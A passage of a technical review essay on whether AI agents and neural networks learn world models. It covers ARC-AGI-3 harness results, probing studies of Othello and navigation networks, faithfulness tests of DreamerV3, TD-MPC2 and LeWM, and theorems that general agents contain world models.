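Replays suggest why each part helped. Without checks against the record, the model changed its program to explain a piece on the third level of one game. The old version had reproduced all 16 moves from the first level, but the new one reproduced only one. Without the rule about stopping, the model began a 43-action plan that required using a refuelling station twice. The station disappeared after the first action, contradicting the program, but the model kept following the plan until the player ran out of energy.

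A program can also preserve a rule for a long time. In MazeBench, a world of 256 rooms with 100 gems, GPT-6 Astra learned in one room that a player on ice slides until something stops it. Almost 25,000 actions later, it reached another icy room and added the new layout to its program. The old movement code produced a 38-action route to a gem, and every prediction along the way was correct. Over the whole run, GPT-6 Astra collected 33 gems, more than the median of 29 for the 50 best human players, although the best people collected 80.

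The ARC-AGI-3 result comes from the public games. The models had not memorised the solutions, because their training data ended before those games came out, but the designers of a harness can study the games. So the gains on DiG-bench and MazeBench are better evidence that the method is general.

### Why memory between moves mattered so much

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.78% on the private games, far above earlier models. OpenAI still found the score puzzlingly low, since the same model had beaten much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to the standard harness.

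These models reason privately before each move, and the harness discarded that reasoning afterwards. The models could still see their past moves and some brief notes, but not the ideas and plans behind those moves, so they had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

An agent in this position can't easily run an experiment that takes several steps. It may move a block to test a rule, then forget which rule it was testing. The current grid looks the same whether or not the agent has ruled out a theory, so the agent must store what it has learned somewhere else.

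OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarized the history that would otherwise have been dropped. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, told The Decoder that such settings are acceptable if they are general features available to all customers and testers report them clearly.

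The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, compares the standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, with the provider's, which preserves its private reasoning and summarises long histories:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
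| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model needed a lot of reasoning to make up for what it had lost with the standard harness, but extra effort made almost no difference when its reasoning was preserved.

### From below 1% to 100%

These are the main results on the private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50% |
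| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | provider's | 99.9% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with the provider's harness.

At maximum effort with the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

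The human baseline is demanding because it excludes people who failed to complete a level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48%. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, much more than a human tester, who cost about $13 per attempt plus a $5 bonus for winning.

Smaller systems have also improved. According to Faisal, the team Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning programs can run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents try a few actions at a time and save both confirmed and rejected rules in files, so that they don't test the rejected ones again.

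### Does the model still need a separate program?

GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% without Schema. In the standard harness, it invented a compact notation for its notes, which recorded positions, rules and planned moves in order. When ARC Prize let it run code in a different harness, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened.

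*Tycho* (2026), by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, measured how much an executable model helps recent language models. GPT-6.2 models built one on their own and used 2 to 6% fewer actions with it than without it. Claude models built one only when the harness scheduled it, and then used 6 to 14% fewer actions at about three times the cost.

These savings are much smaller than the gains from Schema a few months earlier. The strongest models can apparently do much of the proposing and checking in their own reasoning, as long as they can remember it. GPT-6 Astra still described a model of the game in some detail in its notes. A separate program still has an advantage, because a person can read it and rerun it on old evidence.

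### Testing the model instead of the score

Winning a game is indirect evidence that an agent has understood it, as the false teleporting theory showed. WorldTest, a protocol that Archana Warrier and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests understanding more directly. The agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward. It then faces questions in a related environment, without knowing them in advance.

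AutumnBench, the team's version of this test, has 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks. In some tasks the agent must fill in a hidden part of a sequence. In others it must plan how to reach a goal, or notice when one of the world's rules has changed. To notice the change, the agent needs to know what should have happened, so a memorised winning sequence isn't enough.

In the original comparison, 517 people outperformed three leading models, and giving the models more computation helped in only some of the worlds. People also reset the world more often and more often waited to see what happened when they did nothing, which is a simple control experiment. But those models came out in 2025, well before the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, so the result is weak evidence about models at the end of 2026.

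### What clean games leave out

ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The set also includes only games that at least two people solved within half an hour, so people can work out their rules fairly quickly. This excludes problems that take long trial and error, such as opening a combination lock without the code.

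The games also don't test most of the difficulties that come from poor sensors. The grid is free of noise, and the player receives it already arranged in rows and columns, whereas Pierce and Kuipers's robot had to discover how its sensors were arranged. Some games have hidden state, but the player mainly lacks instructions and spare moves. MazeBench, which shows one room at a time and requires much longer exploration, was still difficult in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra found 23% of the gems with the standard tools.

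An agent in a noisy world would also have to check its rules against the record differently. Schema treats a single wrong prediction as a reason to revise the program. If a sensor misreads once in a hundred times, even a perfect program has about an 8% chance of matching a record of 252 moves. An agent that insisted on a perfect match would keep inventing rules to explain the errors. Instead, the agent would need to judge each rule by how probable it makes the whole record, as Solomonoff's method can, and repeat experiments to distinguish sensor errors from real effects.

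In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to guess the goal, but completing a level confirms the guess. Many tasks outside games have no such signal, so an agent could learn exactly how its environment works without finding out what anyone wanted it to do there.

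## Do neural networks discover the structure when trained only to predict or to act?

The systems that solved ARC-AGI-3 proposed rules and tested them. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights so that it predicts the next item in a sequence better or earns more reward, without requiring it to propose or test rules. Anything the network learns about its environment is a by-product.

A perfect predictor must track the hidden state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved this for finite automata in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They showed that a model that always gives exactly the right set of possible next symbols also reproduces every longer sequence the automaton allows. A long sequence is a chain of next symbols, so a model that confuses two different states, such as two cells of the ring, must eventually get a next symbol wrong.

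Real networks are only nearly perfect, which is a much weaker condition. Imagine a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, names a legal move for more than 99% of possible boards, because columns are rarely full.

Benjamin Spiegel argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that networks will usually learn a collection of rules of thumb instead of a model of the world if the rules are easier to learn, because training to predict the next symbol keeps only what helps with that prediction. Training on reward carries the same risk, since an agent that always works in the same building can memorise the route, while one that has to find its way around many buildings may need a map.

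### Othello

The best-known evidence that networks learn hidden state comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out a disc's colour means following every capture.

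In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on such lists. Each square appeared as an arbitrary symbol, and the network was given neither the board nor the rules. After 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory of particular games can't explain this. When the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

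The team then used probes to look for a representation of the board in the network. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a fact, such as the contents of one square, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally). The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network, whose activations still contain some information about the moves.

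A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which means it was using something like a board to predict moves.

Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had failed in this study. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum can express that combination. Linear probes worked when the discs were labelled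 "mine" and "yours", and adding or subtracting a vector in the activations was enough to control the network's moves.

Later work partly confirmed these results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that their internal representations of the same positions were very similar, which would be surprising if each had learned its own ad hoc rules. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, whereas a program that tracked the board exactly should be about as accurate on the second move as on the first.

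### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Othello players see the whole board, so the network only has to reconstruct it. When the hidden state is uncertain, a good predictor needs a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers learn one.

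Their main example was Mess3, a process with three hidden states that produces the letters A, B and C. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses a version in which the state stays the same 90% of the time and produces its own letter 85% of the time. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should give the three states probabilities of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the probabilities become (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), since either the state has changed or it produced another state's letter at least once.

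Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with each corner standing for certainty about one state. Different histories lead to different points, and for Mess3 the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next letter. They looked for a flat, two-dimensional slice of its 64 internal numbers that matched the correct beliefs, and found the fractal there. It appeared gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the pattern collapsed to a blob, so the method alone didn't produce the fractal.

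In Mess3, however, different beliefs usually give different predictions for the next letter, so a network might be representing only those predictions. In a simpler process, which repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees "0, 1" knows that a random bit comes next, followed by a 0. After "1, 0", the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time.

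The team used a harder process of this type, in which every third bit is 1 if the two before it differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit prediction. Distances between the transformer's internal states closely matched distances between the belief states ($R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2$ of 0.31). The full pattern was visible only when the team combined all the layers. Some of it was lost by the last layer, as one would expect if that layer only has to output the next bit.

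The network keeps distinctions that don't affect the next bit because its later predictions can use what it computed earlier. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that studies in 2025 also found this geometry in trained networks. It describes the geometry in a form that, much like predictive state representations, doesn't require the internal states to be probabilities. The evidence is strong for small processes with known states, but the test is hard to repeat on ordinary text because nobody knows the correct belief states to look for.

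### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Training for reward can also produce hidden-state tracking. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated robots to reach a given point in copies of real houses. The robots sensed only how far they had moved and turned, so they couldn't see or feel walls. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal. Their network had a general-purpose memory with no map-like structure built in.

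In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, and their routes were about 63% as efficient as the shortest possible ones. A hand-written wall-following method that was always told the better way to turn was 46% efficient. The agents also followed walls, and they had learned to detect collisions from moves that fell short. They almost never succeeded without memory, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

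To find out what the memory contained, the team let one agent finish a trip and copied its final memory into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent's route was 85% as efficient as the shortest one, because it left out the first agent's detours and sometimes cut through places the first had never visited. It did equally well on the return trip, which it couldn't have done from a memorised list of moves. An agent trained for the same task with an empty memory was 13 percentage points less efficient.

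The team could also reconstruct rough floor plans from the agents' memory. These plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for plans reconstructed from an untrained network's memory. The agents' memory retained little information about where their detours had gone.

Two further results show that the map could easily have failed to appear. An agent trained in only one house, with fixed coordinates, reached every goal there but none in other houses. Wijmans and colleagues also found no convincing evidence of floor plans in the memory of agents with a depth camera. They suggest that sight allows simpler strategies, so the agent has less need for a map.

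Researchers have since found planning as well as maps. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported that an agent trained only on reward in the box-pushing game Sokoban forms plans internally, and that altering those plans changes what it does.

### Routes through Manhattan

Probes show that a network contains information about the state, but not that it uses this information consistently. Vafa and colleagues designed two tests of consistency. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, and a continuation is possible from only one of them, the network should allow it after that history and not the other, even if the continuation is many steps long.

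They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, with its 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north, east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds location | Same place, same continuations | Valid route despite 10% detours |
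|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| nearly shortest | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three networks had learned the city by the usual measures. The first found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, but it rarely recognised that two routes had led to the same intersection. When the researchers replaced one turn in ten with a random legal one, most of its routes failed (last column).

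The team also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors couldn't account for this, since correct routes with errors added at the network's own rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

The large differences between the networks probably come from their data. Shortest routes contain no examples of what happens after a wrong turn, just as the driver who always steers the same way provides no evidence of what steering does. Othello networks differed in a similar way. One trained on random games passed both tests, but one trained on championship games failed to group most of the openings that lead to the same board. When the researchers forced unusual moves, the network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly,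 while the one trained on championship games failed at once.

### Enough of the board, and the wrong law of gravity

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses what it has learned on a new task. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that had reached the same board. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for one with no Othello training. The four other types of network scored higher with Othello training than without it, but none came close to a perfect score of 1.

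The team got a clearer view of what the networks had learned by training them to output the whole board. The boards they produced often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on these boards frequently matched those on the true ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training required.

The same study includes the network that predicted orbits well but got the forces wrong. Its predictions of position had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit its predicted forces, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass, so the force in that sample didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law each time from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

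Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin was a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so its internal representation of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud of points. Without a reliable measure of distance, the network couldn't work out a force that depends on distance.

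Using ordinary numbers for the coordinates fixed this, but the network still fitted ellipses until the researchers limited its view to the last two positions. Newton's law then leaves only one thing to work out:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{F}{m}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the force $F$ bends its path. With two positions, a probe could read the force from the network almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ fell to about 0.9, while a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

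The network with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the more accurate network was the one that didn't learn the physical law. The researchers got a network to learn the law by removing information, and they knew which information to remove because they already knew the law.

### When is a world model faithful?

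These networks predicted sequences and were not designed as world models. DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM are built to predict the effects of an agent's actions, so they might do better. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this in October 2026.

All three encode observations into a latent representation $z$ and predict how it changes, but they learn $z$ in different ways. DreamerV3 must reconstruct the camera image from $z$ and predict rewards. Reconstruction stops the model from discarding the scene, but it gives weight to anything that fills many pixels, such as the background, and may neglect things that a single image doesn't show.

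TD-MPC2 and LeWM predict the encoding of the next observation without reconstructing the image. This lets them ignore unpredictable detail, but they could collapse, giving every image the same encoding. TD-MPC2 avoids this by also predicting reward and future success. LeWM is a joint-embedding model, meaning it learns to predict one encoding from another. It uses no rewards and prevents collapse with the same Gaussian constraint as LeJEPA.

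Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is that predicting inside the model gives the same result as taking the action and encoding what happens:

$$\hat{f}(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$$

The second is that different states of the environment never share the same $z$. This rules out a model that encodes everything as zero.

To measure the first condition, they start a model from the beginning of a recording, give it the actions but no further observations, and compare its prediction after $H$ steps with the encoding of what really happened:

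$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat{z}_H)$$

They call this latent rollout consistency. It is 100% for perfect prediction and 0% for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. They check the second condition with probes for physical quantities such as angles and speeds.

The environments were deliberately easy. In Pendulum, the agent swings a hanging pole upright. In CartPole, it does the same by moving a cart under the pole, and in Reacher it brings the tip of a two-part arm to a target. Three to six numbers describe each state completely. The researchers trained versions of each model on those numbers and others on images. These are the CartPole results, with velocity error given as a percentage of the error of a control that had learned from shuffled answers:

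| Model | Consistency after 10 steps, from state | From images | Velocity error, from state | From images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards from images. LeWM, by contrast, made good short predictions from images but earned only 151 points on CartPole, compared with 757 when it received the true state. Its predictions didn't stay accurate for as long as it takes to swing the pole up.

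The LeWM model that received the true state is an exception to the paper's summary that no model solved its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. It solved the task and was still 99.9% consistent after 30 steps. The failures were mainly in extracting a usable state from images.

### Why images make it harder

A photograph of a pole looks the same whether the pole is swinging left or right. This problem, called aliasing, can be solved by comparing several images, which the models did imperfectly. Across the three environments, probes recovered positions with errors of 0 to 7% in most cases but velocities with errors of 3 to 22%, and the errors were largest when things moved fast.

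When the researchers supplied the true velocities along with the images, TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, and LeWM's rose from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3's consistency fell, perhaps because the velocities reached the part of the model that interprets observations but not the part that predicts without observations.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the camera and passed the five numbers describing CartPole through a fixed scrambling function, which was reversible and so lost no information. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer of it, but failed with two or three. So ordinary training can fail even when each observation contains the full state, which is a condition of the theorem on controlled world models.

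### How an agent succeeds with wrong dynamics

TD-MPC2 looks only three steps ahead. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, it scores a possible plan by

$$\hat{r}_t + \hat{r}_{t+1} + \hat{r}_{t+2} + \hat{V}(\hat{z}_{t+3})$$

The first three terms are predicted rewards, and the last is a learned estimate of all later reward. If that estimate favours states from which the agent has succeeded before, the agent doesn't have to predict the rest of the swing. It also takes only the first action of its plan before looking again, so each new observation corrects its errors. A learned policy helps by suggesting promising actions.

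The researchers tested this explanation by removing the reward, value and policy components and planning with the dynamics alone. Versions trained on the true state still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on Pendulum and CartPole when they planned far enough ahead. Versions trained on images reached only about 550 and 400. Performance on Reacher hardly dropped, because an agent can succeed at that task by looking a single step ahead.

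They did this only for TD-MPC2, so the explanation is less certain for DreamerV3. They also acknowledge that the value and policy networks may contain predictive knowledge of their own. If so, a poor consistency score would show that the explicit world model is wrong, but the agent as a whole might still contain a lot of information about its environment.

The mismatch between reward and accuracy also appeared beyond the three toy tasks, in a large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks with 11 kinds of simulated body. Across tasks, the rank correlation between reward and consistency after 30 steps was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly maximal reward with a consistency close to zero. This model received body states instead of images, so vision can't be the cause. Consistency tended to fall as the number of state variables increased.

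The consistency score is strict and can make a model look worse than it is. In a simulation with perfect dynamics, a little noise in the encoder ruined the score while reward stayed high. But when the researchers converted predictions into physical quantities before scoring them, the models' ranking changed little. Testing the models on the situations their own controllers usually visited didn't help either, in nearly every case.

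### Models trained on large amounts of video

Training on much more data may not be enough to solve the problem. In 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues tested video generators from 2024 or earlier on filmed physical events, such as objects colliding or liquids flowing. They scored how closely each generated continuation matched the real one, with 100% meaning as close as two recordings of the same event. The best model scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora made the most convincing-looking videos but scored about 10%, so realism was a poor guide to physical accuracy.

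Models that predict latent representations have done better on some tests of physics, including the impossible clips that Garrido and colleagues used. On IntPhys 2, a harder version of that test with more complex scenes, released in June 2025, people were nearly perfect, while most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. But that month Meta also introduced V-JEPA 2, a latent predictor trained on more than a million hours of video. With only about 62 additional hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple grasping and placing in unfamiliar laboratories. As with TD-MPC2, a model can be accurate enough to control something without being accurate about physics in general.

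In 2026 Sonia Joseph and colleagues looked for representations of physical quantities in V-JEPA 2 and another large video model by using probes and disabling selected parts of the models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that this kind of study doesn't show whether a model's predictions stay accurate over many steps.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as having a world model. Probes measure whether the state can be read from the network, while the Manhattan tests check whether the network treats a state the same way regardless of the route that led to it. The network trained on random walks passed the probe test 99% of the time and the Manhattan test only half the time, so either side could cite it as evidence.

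The rest seems to depend on whether a shortcut was available. Networks recovered more of the structure when their data included unusual moves and wrong turns, when they had to handle many houses instead of one, and when they couldn't see the walls or look back over a whole orbit. With expert data, a single setting or a richer view, a simpler solution was usually good enough. This also fits the positive results. The belief-state experiments, for instance, used processes in which a network that ignored the hidden state would soon make worse predictions.

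If this explanation is right, more data of the same kind should help less than more varied data. Researchers could test this by training one type of network on one environment, changing only the variety of the experience, and comparing the versions on probes, consistency between histories, long predictions and transfer to new tasks. The Manhattan study comes closest to this test, but its random-walk network also had far more data than the others, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route network. Variety is the more likely cause of the better map, but the amount of data may have contributed.

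## Does a general agent need this capacity?

The view that a general agent needs this capacity combines the claim that it must contain a world model with the separate claim that it must be able to build one itself from limited input. An agent can have a model without building it, as a delivery robot does when it leaves the factory with a complete map of its building. A general agent's model may not need to be accurate, since an agent can balance a pole with an inaccurate model of how the pole moves.

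### The world as its own best model

Early AI programs often used hand-written models. SHRDLU, from the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on a simulated table, but according to Quanta Magazine, such models couldn't handle more realistic settings. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that robots should do without hand-written models. "The world is its own best model," he wrote, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

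His group's robots Tom and Jerry were toy cars with four sensors that each detected only whether something was close. One layer of control steered the car away from obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third made it follow moving things. Together, the layers made the car chase things without hitting them, although no layer had that goal. The program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. He acknowledged that the same dates could mean that progress sped up once animals had symbols. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own, but this was evidence only about the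 robots of 1990.

Tom and Jerry did the same thing wherever they were, and nobody could give them a new destination. Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in the same laboratory, kept a map of landmarks so that it could travel to a chosen place. Brooks accepted partial models like this one, suited to a robot's task, but rejected the complete, objective models of traditional AI. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study, quotes his reply to critics who thought he rejected all representation.

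### How choices reveal a model

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), a later, retitled version of their paper, Richens, Abel and colleagues give a mathematical argument that a general agent needs a world model. Their agent fully observes its environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and it can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal made of sub-goals that it must achieve in order. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger. The depth $n$ of a goal is its number of sub-goals, which is three in this example.

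The failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ achieves it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that this bound holds for every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must press it ten times, and its first action commits it to the door opening either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times.

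| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ | Chance of more than $r$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | more than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | more than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | at most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | at most 4 |

An observer who doesn't know how the button works can ask the agent about each $r$ and see that its choice switches at 3. For a perfect agent, this means the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. A less reliable agent's choices give a less precise estimate. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may choose any outcome at least half as likely as the better one, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

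Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment. If $P$ is a true transition probability and $\hat{P}$ is the observer's estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each press takes two sub-goals, so a goal of depth $n$ has room for about $(n-1)/2$ presses. The bound is the ordinary statistical uncertainty from that many presses, divided by $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. For $P = 0.5$:

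| Depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

The first bound is useless, since a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. The last row shows that even an agent with a high failure rate must encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 allow an error of almost 0.005, about five times the probability, so a competent agent's model could leave out a rare disaster.

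### Agents that need no model

Suppose one lever lights a lamp 60% of the time and another lights it 30% of the time. An agent that only wants the lamp lit at the next step pulls the first lever. It would do the same if the figures were 90% and 10%, so we can't infer either probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent needs no model of these probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes, because its choices are compatible with any value of a given transition probability.

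This is compatible with Brooks's robots, which mostly reacted to whatever was near them. The either-or goals are harder because the agent has to commit before it sees any result, and sensing the world more often wouldn't help it at that point. But many practical tasks let an agent act, observe the result and correct itself. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to the idea that all intelligent behaviour could work like Brooks's robots Tom and Jerry, but a weak objection to building particular robots that way.

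### Agents that fail at some goals

An agent would also struggle to keep its failure rate below one limit for every goal. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best possible one to complete each sub-goal is only 37% as likely to complete 100 in a row, and 0.004% as likely to complete 1,000. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this more generally for agents that choose each action from the current state and goal alone. Unless such an agent is perfect, its failure rate will exceed any given limit below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but the theorem's assumption becomes less realistic as its error bound gets tighter.

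Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. An agent that shops online may need to know exactly what the checkout button does, but nothing about pages it never visits. If it does well on goals that test the button, its choices must encode an accurate probability for the transition the button causes. The tester must already know the true probability, so the procedure can check an agent's model but can't reveal facts the tester doesn't know.

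Nayebi assumes only that the agent performs well on average. If an agent can achieve one side of an either-or goal 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, choosing the wrong side loses 57% of the achievable success. An agent that loses 5% on average over such goals can therefore choose wrongly at most about 9% of the time. A simulation by Richens and colleagues, with 20 states and five actions, also suggests that good average performance is enough. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which made the bound in their own theorem useless, but they still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

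### Random choices and unseen states

The original theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extended it to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin on every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices give no information about the environment. For the button example with $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 50 presses, the bound for random agents is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

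Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose a perfect agent can aim either for the door to open on the next press or for it to stay shut for several presses in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance that it stays shut for three presses is 34%, and for four presses 24%. The agent will therefore choose the goal of three shut presses over the goal of one opening, but will switch to the opening when the alternative is four shut presses. An observer can infer from these two choices that the door opens between about 28% and 32% of the time.

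The extension to partial observation is more surprising, because it applies even when every state gives the same reading. The result holds because the goals still refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time. An agent that can't tell where it is can wander at random until it has pressed the button often enough. Only its first choice requires knowledge, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if delays were penalized. If the goals referred to readings instead, an agent whose readings never changed could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the environment.

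Nayebi's version starts from predictions about readings, which is closer to an agent's real situation. An agent whose memory doesn't separate the two dark cells of the ring must bet the same way on the next reading in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. To perform well, the agent therefore has to remember which cell it is in, as long as its goals depend on the difference.

### Where the model came from

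Cifuentes's extreme case also shows why containing a model is different from discovering one. An agent whose readings never change can't learn the transition probabilities from its sensors. If it still makes the right choices, either a designer must have supplied the knowledge, or a training process must have rewarded the agent based on information that its sensors didn't provide.

Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have "learned" its world model, but their proof applies to a finished agent regardless of how it came to exist. They also describe how to construct a perfect agent by planning with the true transition probabilities. A short note on the theorem, *A quantitative demonstration based on MDPs of the increasing need*, describes the model as "learnt or given", which is more accurate.

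The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, either. A gigantic table listing the best action for every history and goal would pass the test, and the observer, not the agent, would turn its entries into probabilities. In practice, one network may both predict observations and choose actions. Zhu describes how a single system can do this without a separate model for each.

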